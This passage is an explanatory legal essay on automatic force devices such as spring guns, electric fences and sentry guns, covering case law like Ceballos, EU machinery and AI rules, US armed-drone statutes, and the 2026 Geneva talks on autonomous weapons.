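A low-energy electric fence around a builder's yard usually meets all three conditions, and so does barbed wire. A sound barrier probably does too if people can leave the room and its volume is within safe limits. The paintball camera is more doubtful, since its aim at a moving person is uncertain and a ball in the eye can blind someone.

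The unattended stunner in the 1999 patent would be very unlikely to meet the first condition, because it shocks its victim for at least ten minutes. It also fails the in-person test. A guard may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser, normally after asking him to leave, but may not keep shocking someone who has collapsed.

Warnings therefore matter for mild devices but hardly at all for deadly ones. A sign can make an electric fence reasonable because people who read it can stay away, but it can't give the owner the right to shoot them.

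California's fence at Calipatria prison is lawful because the state authorises it for convicted prisoners. A private owner who built the same fence around a warehouse would be in much the same legal position as the Brineys, even if he posted warning signs.

In Great Britain, it would usually be illegal for a shop even to possess an automatic stunner. The Firearms Act 1968 prohibits private possession of weapons designed to discharge electricity or noxious substances such as pepper spray, whether a person or a sensor fires them.

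### Would a system that recognises people change the answer?

A spring gun only reacts to a door opening, but a modern camera may be able to recognise the owner's family, notice raised hands and see whether someone is carrying a knife. *Ceballos* rested partly on the limits of devices in 1974, so an owner could argue that the court's reasoning no longer covers his system.

The argument has some merit. A householder who wakes at night and picks up a pistol is frightened and can't see well, and people have shot their own relatives this way. A machine has no life of its own to protect, so its designer can make it speak first, wait, and fire only once someone attacks. Also, if a healthy man may lawfully stun an attacker in his bedroom, it seems unfair to deny a paralysed man a device that would do the same.

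But better recognition would not have helped the Brineys or Ceballos. Katko was a thief, and the boys at Ceballos's garage planned to steal. Both guns hit the kind of person their owners had set them for, and the owners still lost because theft from an empty building doesn't justify serious injury. A device that recognised firefighters could avoid shooting them, but that would not justify shooting a burglar to protect a box of tools.

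The legal case for automatic force is stronger when somebody is at home and in danger. Self-defence normally depends on what the defender reasonably believed at that moment, but an owner who is asleep has no belief about the person at the door. A court could instead ask whether he had good reason, when he switched the system on, to think it would use force only when he could have done so lawfully. As at the builder's yard, collecting the records to show this would take decades.

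A button by the bed gives much of the same protection and leaves the decision to the person in danger. A paralysed owner could use voice or eye movement instead. The strongest candidate for an exception would be a less-lethal system with a fixed limit on its shots, and a legislature could define that exception more safely than a jury could after somebody has been hurt.

### European product and AI rules

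Liability for injuries comes too late for the first victim, so governments also regulate products before sale. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements read like a list of the failures that unattended weapons ought to survive:

- A fault in the hardware or software of the control system must not create a hazard, and neither must a foreseeable attack by an outsider.
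- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- Nothing may stop it from halting once someone has given a stop command.
- Losing power, or getting it back, must not create a danger.
- If the controls are wireless, a broken connection must not create a danger either.

The regulation also requires that machines that learn stay within their defined task and space of movement, and that they can be corrected at any time. A company selling a warehouse robot will therefore have to show what the robot does when the radio link fails.

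The regulation excludes "weapons, including firearms", and machinery specially designed for military or police use. The exclusion has a sensible basis, since a rule that forbids hazards can't be applied to a product meant to be hazardous. But a patrol robot that must fail safely when unarmed may escape the rules altogether once it is fitted with a pepper gun. Legislators could have exempted only the weapon's intended effect and kept the requirements on faults, unexpected starting and lost connections.

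The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A sentry gun sold to both an army and a private security firm is not exclusively military, so in principle the Act covers its civilian use. The Act's strictest duties, which include human oversight and resilience to faults, apply only to "high-risk" systems. The list of high-risk uses includes identifying people by their faces at a distance and certain police work, but not private guards' use of machines that apply force. A stunner that detects a human shape without trying to identify anyone might therefore not be high-risk.

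The table shows where some devices probably fall. Classification of a real product would depend on its design and on national authorities.

| Device in the EU | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Main remaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol robot | Applies | Applies if it uses AI | Both sets of rules |
| Paintball camera | Excluded if authorities treat it as a weapon | High-risk if it identifies strangers by face | National weapons law and liability for injury |
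| Stunner that detects any person | Excluded as a weapon | Probably not high-risk | National weapons law and liability for injury |
| Sound barrier | Probably outside, as it is not a moving machine | Outside unless it uses AI | Electrical and general product safety rules |
| Electric security fence | Outside, as it has no moving parts | Outside | National rules and technical standards |
| Police robot with a weapon | Excluded if specially designed for police | Applies, with heavy duties only for listed uses | Police and human rights law |
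| Army sentry gun | Excluded | Excluded | The law of war |

The EU's main safety law for electrical equipment also excludes electric fence controllers, so a fence designed to shock people falls outside both of the obvious regulations. The gap matters most for the stunner, because fences at least have technical standards that limit the energy of each pulse.

Locked exits are better covered than any of these devices, since building codes deal directly with power cuts and fire alarms.

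### Armed drones and robots in the United States

American legislators have mainly tried to control who may arm a machine. A 2018 federal law bans operating a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The law defines a dangerous weapon as one that can readily cause death or serious injury, so a drone that sprays pepper gel may not be covered. States including Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin have made it a crime to arm a drone, with varying exceptions.

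A 2015 North Dakota law forbids police to use drones carrying lethal weapons. The original bill would also have banned less-lethal weapons, but legislators narrowed it, so police can still equip drones with stunners or tear gas.

Ground robots have attracted fewer laws. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Officers controlled the robot, so this was an ordinary use of police force with an unusual tool. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023, with support from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, proposed to ban the sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, with some exceptions.

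These drone laws do not prescribe a default state. If the FAA or a state authorises an armed drone, what it does after losing its link depends on the conditions officials attach to the permission. An owner who installs an automatic gun at home may be liable under older law. California, for example, makes it a felony to set a concealed device designed to cause great bodily injury to an "unsuspecting person", and *Ceballos* covers deadly devices that aren't hidden.

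### What states agreed in Geneva

Private property law hardly applies to armies. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and treaties deal with mines, but no treaty specifically covers weapons that choose their own targets. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do about this, and the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November.

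Countries agreed to draw up an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, explains that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, an expert group will recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol is still possible. The decision places no new limits on anyone's weapons.

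Seven countries that supported a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. They included Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise of 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. The conference kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

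Support for a treaty is broad, though the counts measure different things. By early September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). By November the figure was nearly 100, according to a swissinfo report reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). On 29 October, 163 states voted for a United Nations resolution that calls for negotiating an instrument. A state can vote for such a resolution without committing itself to a treaty, so the lower figures are a better guide to which states would accept one.

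The CCW decides by consensus, so the number of states on each side matters little. Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had already said that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript.

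The United States also resisted a binding mandate. At the September meeting its delegate praised the experts' progress and asked for more time, smaller technical groups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate wanted to clarify how existing law applies before anyone wrote new rules. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation looked for a compromise in November, while Russia did not act in good faith. These diplomats were negotiating against Russia, but Russia's public position is consistent with their account.

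Reports of the European position conflict. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a binding law, but also reports that European states supported or were open to a new protocol. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever wording could get consensus, so it probably wanted more than it was prepared to insist on. Türkiye took a firmer position, declaring in the expert group's closing session that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

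The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. It argued before the conference that software that targets people would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that such weapons could spread to police and security forces, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. This is close to the reasoning in *Ceballos*. Whoever sets the machine has to decide in advance that force will be necessary, but necessity depends on what the person in front of it is doing at the time.

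The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a legitimate target while it carries troops, but unlike a tank it can return to civilian use, and it may be taking children to school when the weapon finds it.

Because a binding protocol requires consensus, opponents will have a second chance to block it in 2028, even after taking part in two years of drafting. Supporters could then write a treaty elsewhere, as states did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. They would get clear rules sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

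### Does the draft deal with failure?

An early draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, dated 18 December 2025, included some sensible limits for a machine that may lose contact with its operator. It would have forbidden the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also proposed that states limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and that a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly without a person's involvement.

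By July 2026 the draft also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The group removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability before it adopted its report in September. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. France noted that the limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were also missing, and listed them among the subjects for further work.

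The adopted text still has a definition, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk. The chair's explanation of the definition distinguishes attacking a particular formation that soldiers have identified from attacking any object in a class they have described. On that reading, the definition would probably exclude the CBU-105's warheads when a commander releases them over a chosen group of tanks, but it would cover a drone that searches a city for propane tanks.

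The December draft had one clause on a weapon's default state, under which States should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. It is unclear whether the adopted report kept this clause. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts, but Panama complained that the adopted report lacked some practical measures for applying human control.

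The "and/or" is a serious weakness because it would let a state choose only the first option. A weapon that an operator can switch off only by radio would comply, even though jamming can block the signal. The clause also sets no time limit and does not mention lost power, faulty sensors or a broken link. The 1907 convention's one-hour rule for drifting mines is stricter because it does not depend on a signal.
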